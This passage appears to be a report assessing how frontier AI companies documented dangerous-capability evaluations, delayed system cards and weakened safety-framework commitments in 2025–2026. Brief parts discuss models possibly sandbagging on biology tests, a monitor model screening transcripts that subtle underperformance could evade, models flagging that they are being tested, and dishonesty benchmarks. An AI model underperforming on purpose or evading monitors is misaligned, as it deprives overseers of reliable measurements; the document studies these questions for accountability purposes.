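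Noosphere89, a commenter on the review, offered a reasonable defence of the companies, arguing that these tests do not require long-term memory or learning on the job, so models look more useful in them than they are in real work. On that view, a company is right to set its thresholds very high, and weak elicitation matters less. The argument may well be right about the tests, but a company that relies on it should say so and give some evidence of how far test results overstate usefulness in real work. The companies did not do this for biology in any of the three reports.

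### The same reports against a checklist

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) graded the biology and chemistry tests for the same three models. Righetti had critiqued OpenAI's o1 card a year earlier. The three researchers used STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write, which has 28 criteria for what outsiders need to know about a test. The criteria include the number of questions, the exact model version, how well people do on the test, and what result would change the company's conclusion. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests separately, then all three met to settle disagreements.

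OpenAI did best on ProtocolQA, where it at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to that test. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, for LAB-Bench, and Google's was 5 of 19.

Companies often left out information that another had included. For the virology test, only Google gave margins of error, but it omitted the human scores that the other two supplied. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were met in whole or in part by at least one company. No company met the other seven. None of them published a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have proved its conclusion wrong.

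That last omission was Stein-Perlman's main complaint, and STREAM also found it using a written rubric. STREAM reported that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally, so OpenAI probably had some version of the missing step and chose not to publish it.

Reed and colleagues added human scores to Google's chart and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly tied with them on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version in which they had to pick every correct answer instead of just one. Still, the amended chart showed that Gemini was already about as good as the experts, while Google's had shown only that it was improving.

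The test format used in OpenAI's o3 system card also hid an improvement in biology skills. On the easier version of the virology test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. When SecureBio, which made the test, ran the version it recommends, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 card came out.

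A high score on this checklist would not mean that a test was good, because a company can describe a useless test in full. The authors chose these three reports partly because they were among the most detailed available, and some other developers had published too little to grade.

### Whether the biology tests measure the danger

Ho and Berg published their analysis for Epoch AI in June 2025. They looked at eight companies and asked whether the tests, however well reported, could show that a model might help an amateur build a biological weapon. By their count, automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biology tests, half of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google's. Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they ran any such tests.

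Of the three most common question sets, the outside reviewers trusted SecureBio's virology test most. Its questions depend on practical experience and can't simply be looked up. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 percent, nearly twice as high. ProtocolQA is less convincing because it uses published laboratory procedures with errors planted in them, and a real attacker could read the correct procedure. The third set, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, seemed to them closer to a science quiz.

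As with o1-preview, a low score on these tests would have been reassuring, but a high score was ambiguous. By mid-2025 models had outscored the experts on nearly all the public tests, so Ho and Berg could conclude little from them about whether the models were safe.

People who doubt that chatbots make biological attacks much more likely have two further objections, which the companies' tests hardly addressed. Making a weapon takes manual skill, which comes from practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but thought that people could overstate them. Virologists do not single out manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than the others, and many people already have access to laboratories. Trials in which novices do real laboratory work would help, but they could also mislead. Researchers would overestimate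 the danger if they supplied equipment that an attacker would have to find, and underestimate it if they stopped after a few weeks when an attacker would continue for a year.

Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs, but that nobody could rule this out. They therefore thought Anthropic was largely justified in putting Opus 4 under ASL-3. This is probably the right way to read ambiguous evidence, and it makes the decisions on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 harder to defend, because their makers concluded from similarly ambiguous evidence that the models were below the threshold.

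### What the companies did next

None of the three companies seems to have answered Stein-Perlman in public, and none of the 13 comments under his review is identifiably from a company. But before the STREAM comparison came out, Reed and colleagues sent each company's safety team a draft assessment with detailed criticism of its report and invited objections.

Later in 2025, Stein-Perlman wrote in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all now accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. The companies now argued that filters would block harmful answers and that security would stop thieves from copying the models, whereas before they had argued that the models were too weak to help an extremist. OpenAI made this change in July with ChatGPT agent.

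This counts as changed practice on the response scale. It removed much of the problem Stein-Perlman had described, because a company that treats its model as dangerous no longer has to explain why a high score is harmless. There is little reason to credit him for the change, since Anthropic had made it for Opus 4 before he published, and OpenAI had written in April that it expected its models to cross the threshold soon. As models improved, companies would eventually have had to make the same decision anyway.

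One critic had questioned Anthropic's exemption of its smaller models from stricter safeguards. That exemption no longer applies, since the company released both Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 under ASL-3. But Anthropic also reported that Sonnet 4.6 approached or matched the larger Opus 4.6 in several evaluations, which would be reason enough to apply ASL-3 regardless of the criticism.

Google changed less. The version of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card that Reed and colleagues graded dates from June 27, eighteen days after the review, and it still had no human scores for biology. Google later disclosed that the model could execute commands and scripts in its hacking tests and had between 10 and 50 attempts at each challenge. This filled one of the gaps in elicitation, although Google did not link the addition to any critic. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a separate document for its next major model,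 explained that the company sets critical levels by working out the main ways a model could lead to severe harm. That explanation does not connect a level to a test score. Google again reported that its model had passed the alert threshold for hacking without reaching the critical level when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by the document archive ConductAtlas.

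### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

Anthropic's reports changed the most. In February 2026 it published a *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 that runs to more than 200 pages. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had complained about the untested version of o1, reviewed the card's sections on catastrophic risk in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* and quoted them at length.

By 2026, the question in biology was whether the model needed the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, which Anthropic intends for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Unlike in 2025, the company said openly that its automated tests for this were "largely saturated" and no longer helped to rule it out. In a trial on creative biology, people with the model did about twice as well as people without it, though experts did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative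 or likely to succeed. Mowshowitz remarked that some would call a doubling substantial help. Anthropic also described its account of the ASL-4 threat as still preliminary, which he considered close to a violation of its policy. Readers still could not tell which test result would have required ASL-4.

A model would cross the AI research threshold if it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Most of the automated tests here were also too easy for Opus 4.6. In one test of making code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental set-up, more than double its result with the standard one and well above the test's threshold of 300. A company that had tried only the standard set-up would have seen a score below 300, which is the danger Stein-Perlman had described.

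Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It reported that none of them believed the model could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, even with better tools.

The employees had first answered differently. Eleven thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought Opus 4.6 could already do the job. Some of the five who said yes had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, so Anthropic contacted all five. It reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Mowshowitz wondered whether the employees had taken this as a reminder not to say yes, which nobody outside Anthropic can know. But if Anthropic contacted only these five, the follow-up could only lower the number of yes answers.

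He also objected to the question, which asked whether replacement was more likely than not. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30 percent, the result would still have been 0 of 16, even though a 30 percent chance is far too high to rule out the ability. This flaw seems serious and easy to fix. Anthropic could ask for probabilities and say in advance which average would trigger the stricter rules.

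Anthropic still had no formal threshold for hacking at any level. Opus 4.6 solved 93 percent of a standard set of hacking exercises, up from 79 percent for the previous version. The forum post *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* quotes Anthropic's admission that it "can no longer use current benchmarks to track capability progression".

Mowshowitz suspected that Opus 4.6 might be holding back on the dangerous biology tests, because its scores on them had hardly moved even though the model had improved a great deal in general. Anthropic had checked for deliberate underperformance by having another Claude model grade 1,000 test transcripts. Its researchers read the suspicious ones and found no explicit case, but Anthropic conceded that a sufficiently subtle attempt could easily have escaped the check.

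Despite these problems, Mowshowitz agreed with the decision to release the model. He accepted that it was close to the research threshold but probably not past it, and he thought other companies' evaluations were substantially worse. He worried that the same process would not reliably give the right answer for the next big model. His main factual points count as confirmed, since most of them came from Anthropic's own admissions.

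The card already addressed part of the problem. In it, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for each new model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely on what it called "difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. This commitment came before Mowshowitz's review, so it was not a response to it. METR later reviewed reports of this kind. In the report for Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own actions, but it set aside deliberate misuse by people, which left the biology question unresolved.

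One Anthropic researcher, Sam Bowman, did reply publicly to a critic on a related point. The outside testing group Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested, and Apollo had too little time to work around this. Saikat Chakrabarti, a candidate for Congress, asked on social media why Anthropic had released the model anyway. Bowman pointed him to the other 75 or so pages of the alignment assessment and to results from two other outside organisations. This reply counts as an explanation on the response scale. One of those organisations was probably the British government's AI Security Institute, which had tested an early version of the model for three working days.

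## Models released without a system card, 2025

Four times in 2025, a developer released a model or product without a system card. Critics could identify what was missing from the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4, but they had no report to examine for these four releases. Developers published three of the missing cards weeks later. OpenAI said it would not publish one for GPT-4.1.

| Release | Date in 2025 | First card | Delay | Company's explanation |
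|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2 | February 25 | 23 days | It did more testing before widening access |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | April 16 | 22 days | The release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | None | – | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | August 20 | 42 days | None |

### What the companies had promised

OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also promised to assess each model's risks before deploying it, to be open about how they did this, and to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders took part. They could withhold details that would increase risk, or whose commercial sensitivity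 was out of proportion to the public benefit of disclosing them.

The Seoul text does not mention system cards and sets no deadline for public reporting. A company that publishes a card three weeks after releasing a model can therefore argue that it has kept its commitment. Releasing a model before assessing its risks would clearly break the commitment, but outsiders can hardly check for this until the card is published.

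OpenAI and Google had also made a more specific pledge at the White House in July 2023. They promised to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases" that were more powerful than the industry's current best, and agreed that the reports should include tests of dangerous capabilities. The pledge tied each report to the model's release, although it too set no deadline in days. xAI did not sign it.

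### Deep Research

Deep Research can browse the web for tens of minutes before writing a long report. OpenAI offered it on February 2 to subscribers on its $200-a-month Pro plan (*Introducing deep research*, 2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog that OpenAI published the system card on February 25, the day it began extending the tool to its $20-a-month subscribers.

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) was late but substantial, with results for both the launched model and a version without safety training. OpenAI rated the model medium in all four of its risk categories, and this was the first time it had rated any model medium for hacking. The card also included the "on the cusp" warning about biological threats that OpenAI repeated for o3 in April.

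OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model before the first launch and tested it further before the wider release. It did not separate the earlier and later results, so readers cannot tell how much of this evidence OpenAI had on February 2. The newsletter Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* mentioned that OpenAI gave some information about its safety tests on request.

The delay is a confirmed problem, since anyone can compare the two dates. It probably did not affect the release, because OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a medium-risk model. But for 23 days customers used a system that OpenAI later described as close to a high-risk threshold, and the public could not read that assessment.

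### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Transformer also noticed within days of the release that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card and that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety". On April 2 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no card a week later. TIME later reported that on April 3 Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had said the model lacked a safety report because the release was "experimental".

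The defence that the release was experimental does not fit the wording of Google's commitments well. The Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", with no exception for experiments. Google had advertised that Gemini led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly claim that the model fell outside that definition. It could argue that an experimental release comes before deployment, because the commitments never define "deploying". That argument is weaker under the White House pledge, which covers "public releases", and people can misuse a model as soon as it is public.

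A developer that is still changing a model has some reason to wait, because a card can go out of date quickly, a problem OpenAI had with o1. But the developer can publish a dated card and revise it, as Google later did. If developers had no duty to report while a model was labeled "experimental", they could put off reporting indefinitely. Gemini 2.0 Pro, for example, was only ever released as experimental, according to a footnote in *Model cards*, Google DeepMind's index of these documents.

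OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1 is better. It argued that the model was not a frontier model because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. The White House pledge covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which GPT-4.1 was not. GPT-4.1 probably fell outside the Seoul definition too, since Deep Research already ran on an early version of o3. On its launch page, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80 percent of the time, but by then GPT-4o was no longer hard to beat. Someone could still argue that GPT-4.1 matched the best models at some particular task, but on the ordinary reading OpenAI did not break its promise.

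Users may still have needed a card, because a less capable model can be easier to manipulate than a stronger one. When OpenAI later added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT, it reported some safety scores, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* summarised. GPT-4.1 scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of resistance to jailbreaks, behind o3 and the small GPT-4o-mini. It scored 0.96 on jailbreaks collected from people, so the weakness may matter little in ordinary use. OpenAI gave an explanation and later part of the missing data, and on the evidence available this was the least important of the four cases.

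### The parliamentarians' letter

Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published on April 16, was six pages long. In it, Google promised that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon", so it nominally met the commitment but left out the part that critics most wanted. According to TIME, a fuller document followed on April 28, 34 days after the model's release. In June, Stein-Perlman criticised the evidence in that document for its lack of human scores and thresholds.

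Google also said it would publish a full safety report only "once per model family". Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, who advises the Center for Democracy and Technology on AI governance, worried that this might leave out versions adapted for work such as coding or cybersecurity. Such versions can behave very differently from the original model.

In late August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI (2025), a campaign group, published it. The signatories accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments and made three demands, which appear in Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. Google should:

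- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
- publish safety reports on a set timetable for every release;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say exactly when they did so.

A Google spokesperson replied that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson added that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, check Google's models as part of development, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

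Google gave TIME more detail. It named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as outside testers, and said it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after the March 25 release, so the institute's tests could not have informed the decision to release it. Google's statement may still be literally true, because it kept developing the model for months, but most readers would assume that the institute had tested Gemini before the release.

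Giving the institute late access did not clearly break the Seoul commitments. The companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the text mentions their home governments, which in Google's case means the United States. Google's failure to say whether British or American government testers had seen the model is harder to defend. It had promised to explain how governments were involved, but had not answered when Fortune asked in April. It is difficult to see what the promise was for if a company need not answer that question about its best model, though Google could say that a general account of its methods was enough.

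The missing card and the missing information about testers are both confirmed problems, but how much they matter is less certain. If Google had finished its dangerous-capability tests by March 25, it was slow to write them up but had kept the more important promise. Google says it tested the model first, and nothing in the public record contradicts this, but a 34-day gap gives outsiders some reason to question how complete the tests were.

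In its documented reply, Google mostly disputed the charge. The letter also seems to have led Google to disclose useful information about government testing. Google gave names and a rough date, after earlier failing to answer a media request on the subject. It did not accept the proposed definition of deployment or the timetable in its statement to Fortune or its reported answers to TIME.

### xAI's missing card and late framework

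xAI launched Grok 4 on Wednesday, July 9. The day before, the Grok chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". According to Axios's *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025), xAI's owner, Elon Musk, did not mention this during the hour-long demonstration, but did say that Grok 4 was "better than Ph.D. level". After that, xAI could not easily have argued that this was not a frontier model, and it did not try.

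Willison pointed out on July 10 that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. Futurism reported that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that xAI had published nothing about dangerous capabilities. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". Both worked for competitors, as Barak acknowledged, but the card's absence was easy to check. xAI did not answer when a reporter asked whether a card existed (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no results.

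xAI also lacked a finished safety framework. Under the Seoul commitments it owed one by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. On February 10 xAI (2025) published a document marked "draft", which it expected to apply only to models "not currently in development", and promised an updated version within three months. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracked the Seoul promises, reported on February 19 that most of the signatories, including xAI, had fallen short. The three months ran out on May 10, and Grok 4 came out two months after that.

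xAI published its framework and the Grok 4 card on August 20. The framework was 102 days past xAI's own deadline and about six months past the one agreed in Seoul.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) contained evidence that would have been useful in July. It reported that the model scored 60 to 71 percent on SecureBio's virology test, roughly three times the experts' average. xAI used only the questions without images, so the comparison is inexact, but the gap is very large. The model also scored above the experts on the laboratory-procedures test BioLP-Bench, at 44 to 47 percent. xAI called biology the "area of highest concern". It had added filters to block requests about biological and chemical weapons, and it judged the overall risk of malicious use to be low with those filters in place.

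That conclusion depends on the filters, and xAI published no direct measurement of how well they worked. It reported only that the model answered between 0 and 1 percent of a broad set of criminal requests. It also did not say when it had installed the filters. The results describe the versions "now available to our customers", meaning those available in August. Readers therefore cannot tell which safeguards the model had on July 9, or whether xAI sold a model with these virology scores for weeks without safeguards that it later thought necessary. OpenAI had been more cautious with ChatGPT agent in July.

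Some of the remaining evidence is weak. xAI cited "third-party testing" to support its view that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but did not name the tester or give the results. xAI also did not test the model's radiological or nuclear knowledge, arguing that governments already restrict the relevant information and materials.

The Future of Life Institute described two numerical limits in xAI's framework when it compared companies' policies. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on a test that xAI built with SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The institute found that xAI had tied neither limit to a particular threat or safeguard.

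Grok 4's dishonesty rate on MASK was 43 percent, low enough to pass under xAI's framework. But the model's card gives no score for the test of restricted biology and chemistry questions. This is a serious omission because that test was the framework's measure of whether the filters made the model safe enough to release.

In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman called the card disappointing and the framework worse, because a model's score on MASK has almost nothing to do with whether it might cause a catastrophe by pursuing its own aims. That seems right, since a scheming model could answer honestly throughout such a test, and a model that is dishonest when a prompt pressures it is a nuisance.

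xAI soon broke even this limit. A week after it published the framework, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article drawing on the Midas Project's tracking. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Yet it had written the limit as a condition for "system deployment", without an exception for coding in that sentence. Gallagher adds that losing control may be a greater risk with coding models, which often act on their own. xAI's next major model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49 percent.

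Of the four missing cards, Grok 4's mattered most because the model had the most alarming published biology scores and the public waited longest to see them. xAI eventually published both documents but did not link them to any critic, and Stein-Perlman wrote that he had received no reply. This partial correction may have resulted as much from xAI's own overdue promise as from the criticism.

### Later releases

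OpenAI published the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* on July 17, 2025, the day it launched the product. It also published a card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. The argument about that model was over the card's contents.

Google changed its practice in some respects. In its May 2025 *Gemini 2.5* announcement, Google said it was taking extra time for safety evaluations before widely releasing Deep Think, a mode that lets the model reason for longer. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) is dated August 1, the day subscribers got access and four weeks before the parliamentarians' letter. Google published a separate safety-framework report for Gemini 3 Pro in November.

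A similar dispute began on February 12, 2026, when Google upgraded Deep Think without publishing a new card. The upgraded mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework requires new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests, which it did not publish.

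A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card. Gallagher suspects that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it, and part of the jump in the score may come from comparing a long-reasoning mode with the ordinary model. Google may also have complied with its framework, if the rule requires it to run new evaluations but not to publish them. Still, for seven days users had a much stronger system and a safety report about its predecessor.

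By then SB 53 was in force, so a delay like Grok 4's could violate it. A company might still avoid the law's requirements by calling a release an upgrade. In December 2025 xAI (2025) rewrote its framework and said that it complied with the act.

xAI has published cards more regularly since Grok 4. It published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) on November 17, the day it released that model and before the act took effect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) is dated April 7, a week before the model became generally available on Google Cloud, though xAI may have offered it to its own users earlier. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, also from 2026, the company wrote that the card's "primary purpose" was to detail what the model could do, so that customers would know where it was most useful.

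## Commitments weakened in revised frameworks, 2024 to 2026

Developers regularly revise their safety frameworks, and some revisions have removed or weakened earlier commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented case. Anthropic published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, kept the old ones online and usually explained what it had changed, so its weakened commitments are easier to find than those of companies that explain less.

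Anthropic's policy originally relied on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The table lists the main commitments that Anthropic loosened.

| Version | Earlier promise | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Test at least every three months, with a fixed safety margin | Test at least every six months, with an informal estimate of future progress |
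| 2.1, March 2025 | Define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards become stricter |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Protect models from theft by most insiders | Exclude "sophisticated" insiders and any working for a state |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Do not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Delay only in certain situations, which depend on competitors |
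| 3.4, July 2026 | Show unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance | Show them to at least 200 employees |

### The October 2024 rewrite

Under the first version, Anthropic had to test again whenever it increased a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) fourfold, or after three months of smaller improvements. The tests also had to leave a buffer, so that even a model with six times the effective compute would stay below the danger threshold. Since Anthropic would test again after a fourfold increase, it should have had a warning before any model became dangerous.

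Version 2.0 extended the three months to six and replaced the buffer with "informal estimates" of how further progress would affect the results. Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance and would instead argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds.

Anthropic announced these changes publicly in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which described the new approach as more flexible and said the company was keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic gave its reasons in a changelog, which it reprinted in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It said the three-month timetable had pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. It also said that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that nobody yet knew how to predict a precise buffer.

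SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, responded by lowering Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5. It objected mainly that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, which are harder for outsiders to check. Comparing the two versions confirms the change, but it is less clear that the old numbers were worth keeping. A sixfold buffer is reassuring only if someone can measure it, and Anthropic admitted that it could not. Models have also since saturated many of the tests with numerical thresholds. But Anthropic also chose to test less often, even though being unable to measure its safety margin was a reason to test more.

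Anthropic also published a review of how well it had followed the first version. Its latest tests had been three days late. Some had lacked basic elicitation, such as repeated attempts or step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic also had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged the risk minimal in every case.

Anthropic had therefore failed to meet both the three-month interval and the buffer, and then relaxed them. On the response scale, this counts as rewriting the rule to fit the practice, though Anthropic admitted the lapses and a three-day delay is trivial. It did not restore the numbers or mention SaferAI in its public log of changes.

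### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 "by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". The company would then know what the next danger looked like before it had a model that might soon pose it. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1 of its framework in March 2025, explaining in the changelog that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels" and that the old approach would add unnecessary complexity.

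Anthropic called the changes in version 2.1 "minor updates" on its web page about policy updates, which probably has more readers than the changelog. It described the new commitment to reconsider its thresholds, but did not say that the commitment replaced an older one.

In May, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported the missing promise in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A company spokesperson told him that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, although Anthropic's changelog lists the removal under March 2025. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

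Anthropic was right about the thresholds, and Lovely updated his article to include its reply. He also clarified that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the web page, did discuss the change. But the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to the next level, and the policy did not include these.

Anthropic broke a promise that would have required it to work out the details of the ASL-4 biological threat before releasing Claude Opus 4. Nine months later, it still had only a preliminary account of that threat when it released Claude Opus 4.6, so the broken promise is a confirmed and fairly important problem. Anthropic mostly disputed the criticism and did not restore the promise. In version 3.0 of its framework, it stopped specifying safeguards for future levels because it had found such lists "overly rigid".

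### A security rule narrowed eight days before a release

ASL-3 also covers how well Anthropic must protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. Before May 2025, the ASL-3 security standard required protection against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign intelligence service. On May 14, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic published version 2.2, which also excluded sophisticated insiders who were not working for a state and state-compromised insiders who were not highly sophisticated.

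Anthropic announced this change on its web page as "a minor revision" to a footnote and explained it in the changelog. It argued that the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak that worked on almost any request than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal a model. It also argued that the danger from automated AI research mostly involved AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

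A safety researcher outside Anthropic objected to the change the day after the release. Anthropic seemed to count anyone with access to "systems that process model weights" as a sophisticated insider, which might include a large share of its technical staff. Criminal hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that cannot stop its own employees may not be able to stop criminals either. The researcher thought the weaker rule was defensible for biological risk but not for AI research, because ASL-3 security would have to be enough until models could dramatically speed up AI progress.

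The timing also suggested that Anthropic might not have met the old standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The researcher accepted that there were innocent explanations, such as temporary security measures that were too expensive to keep, and nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* said that the company had "proactively" launched Opus 4 under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because it could have argued that the model was below the threshold, as OpenAI and Google did with their own models that spring. But the week before, Anthropic had made the higher standard easier to meet.

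The narrower rule is confirmed, but the suspected breach is not. A breach would have mattered because the policy required ASL-3 security for a model if Anthropic could not rule out that it was dangerous. Anthropic published its reasons before anyone complained, so they were not a response to the criticism.

### Version 3.0 and the pause

The largest change came on February 24, 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The 2024 version had publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which said this could require Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. In version 3.0, Anthropic recommended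 safeguards for the whole industry but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) disclosed this change itself and published its reasoning the same day. The company also told Business Insider that it was responding to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

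- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it loses its lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

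Neither promise covers a close race with a careless competitor. Suppose that Anthropic and two rivals all have highly capable models, but one rival has poor safeguards. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second does not apply because one rival is careless. A pause might be most needed in this situation. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack enough information to know which situation it is in. Both promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors, so uncertainty will usually favour carrying on.

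In return, Anthropic promised a risk report every three to six months and a public roadmap of safety goals, though the goals are "not hard commitments". If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that competitors' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company accountable, must approve the risk report. It also promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections.

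GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, confirms in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic dropped the pause commitment without lowering its existing safeguards. GovAI's reaction was negative at first but became more positive on reflection, partly on the grounds that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and he asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

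Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have got the impression that the promises were binding.

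Karnofsky is right that Anthropic never worded its pause commitment as an unconditional promise. But Anthropic had repeated the commitment prominently in 2024, and the public, its employees and other companies had reason to rely on it. A promise that a company can withdraw when rivals behave badly offers little protection in a race, which is when people would most want it. The loss of the commitment is a confirmed problem. It is important because the old wording made inadequate safeguards a reason to stop training, whatever competitors did.

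### The case for dropping the old promises

Frameworks ought to change as developers learn more, and some early rules were poor guesses. Anthropic's first policy, for example, required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. The company later decided that this ability, at the level it had originally described, did not justify those safeguards. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour their thresholds but accepts that a developer must be able to relax its rules, because otherwise it would never dare to make strict ones.

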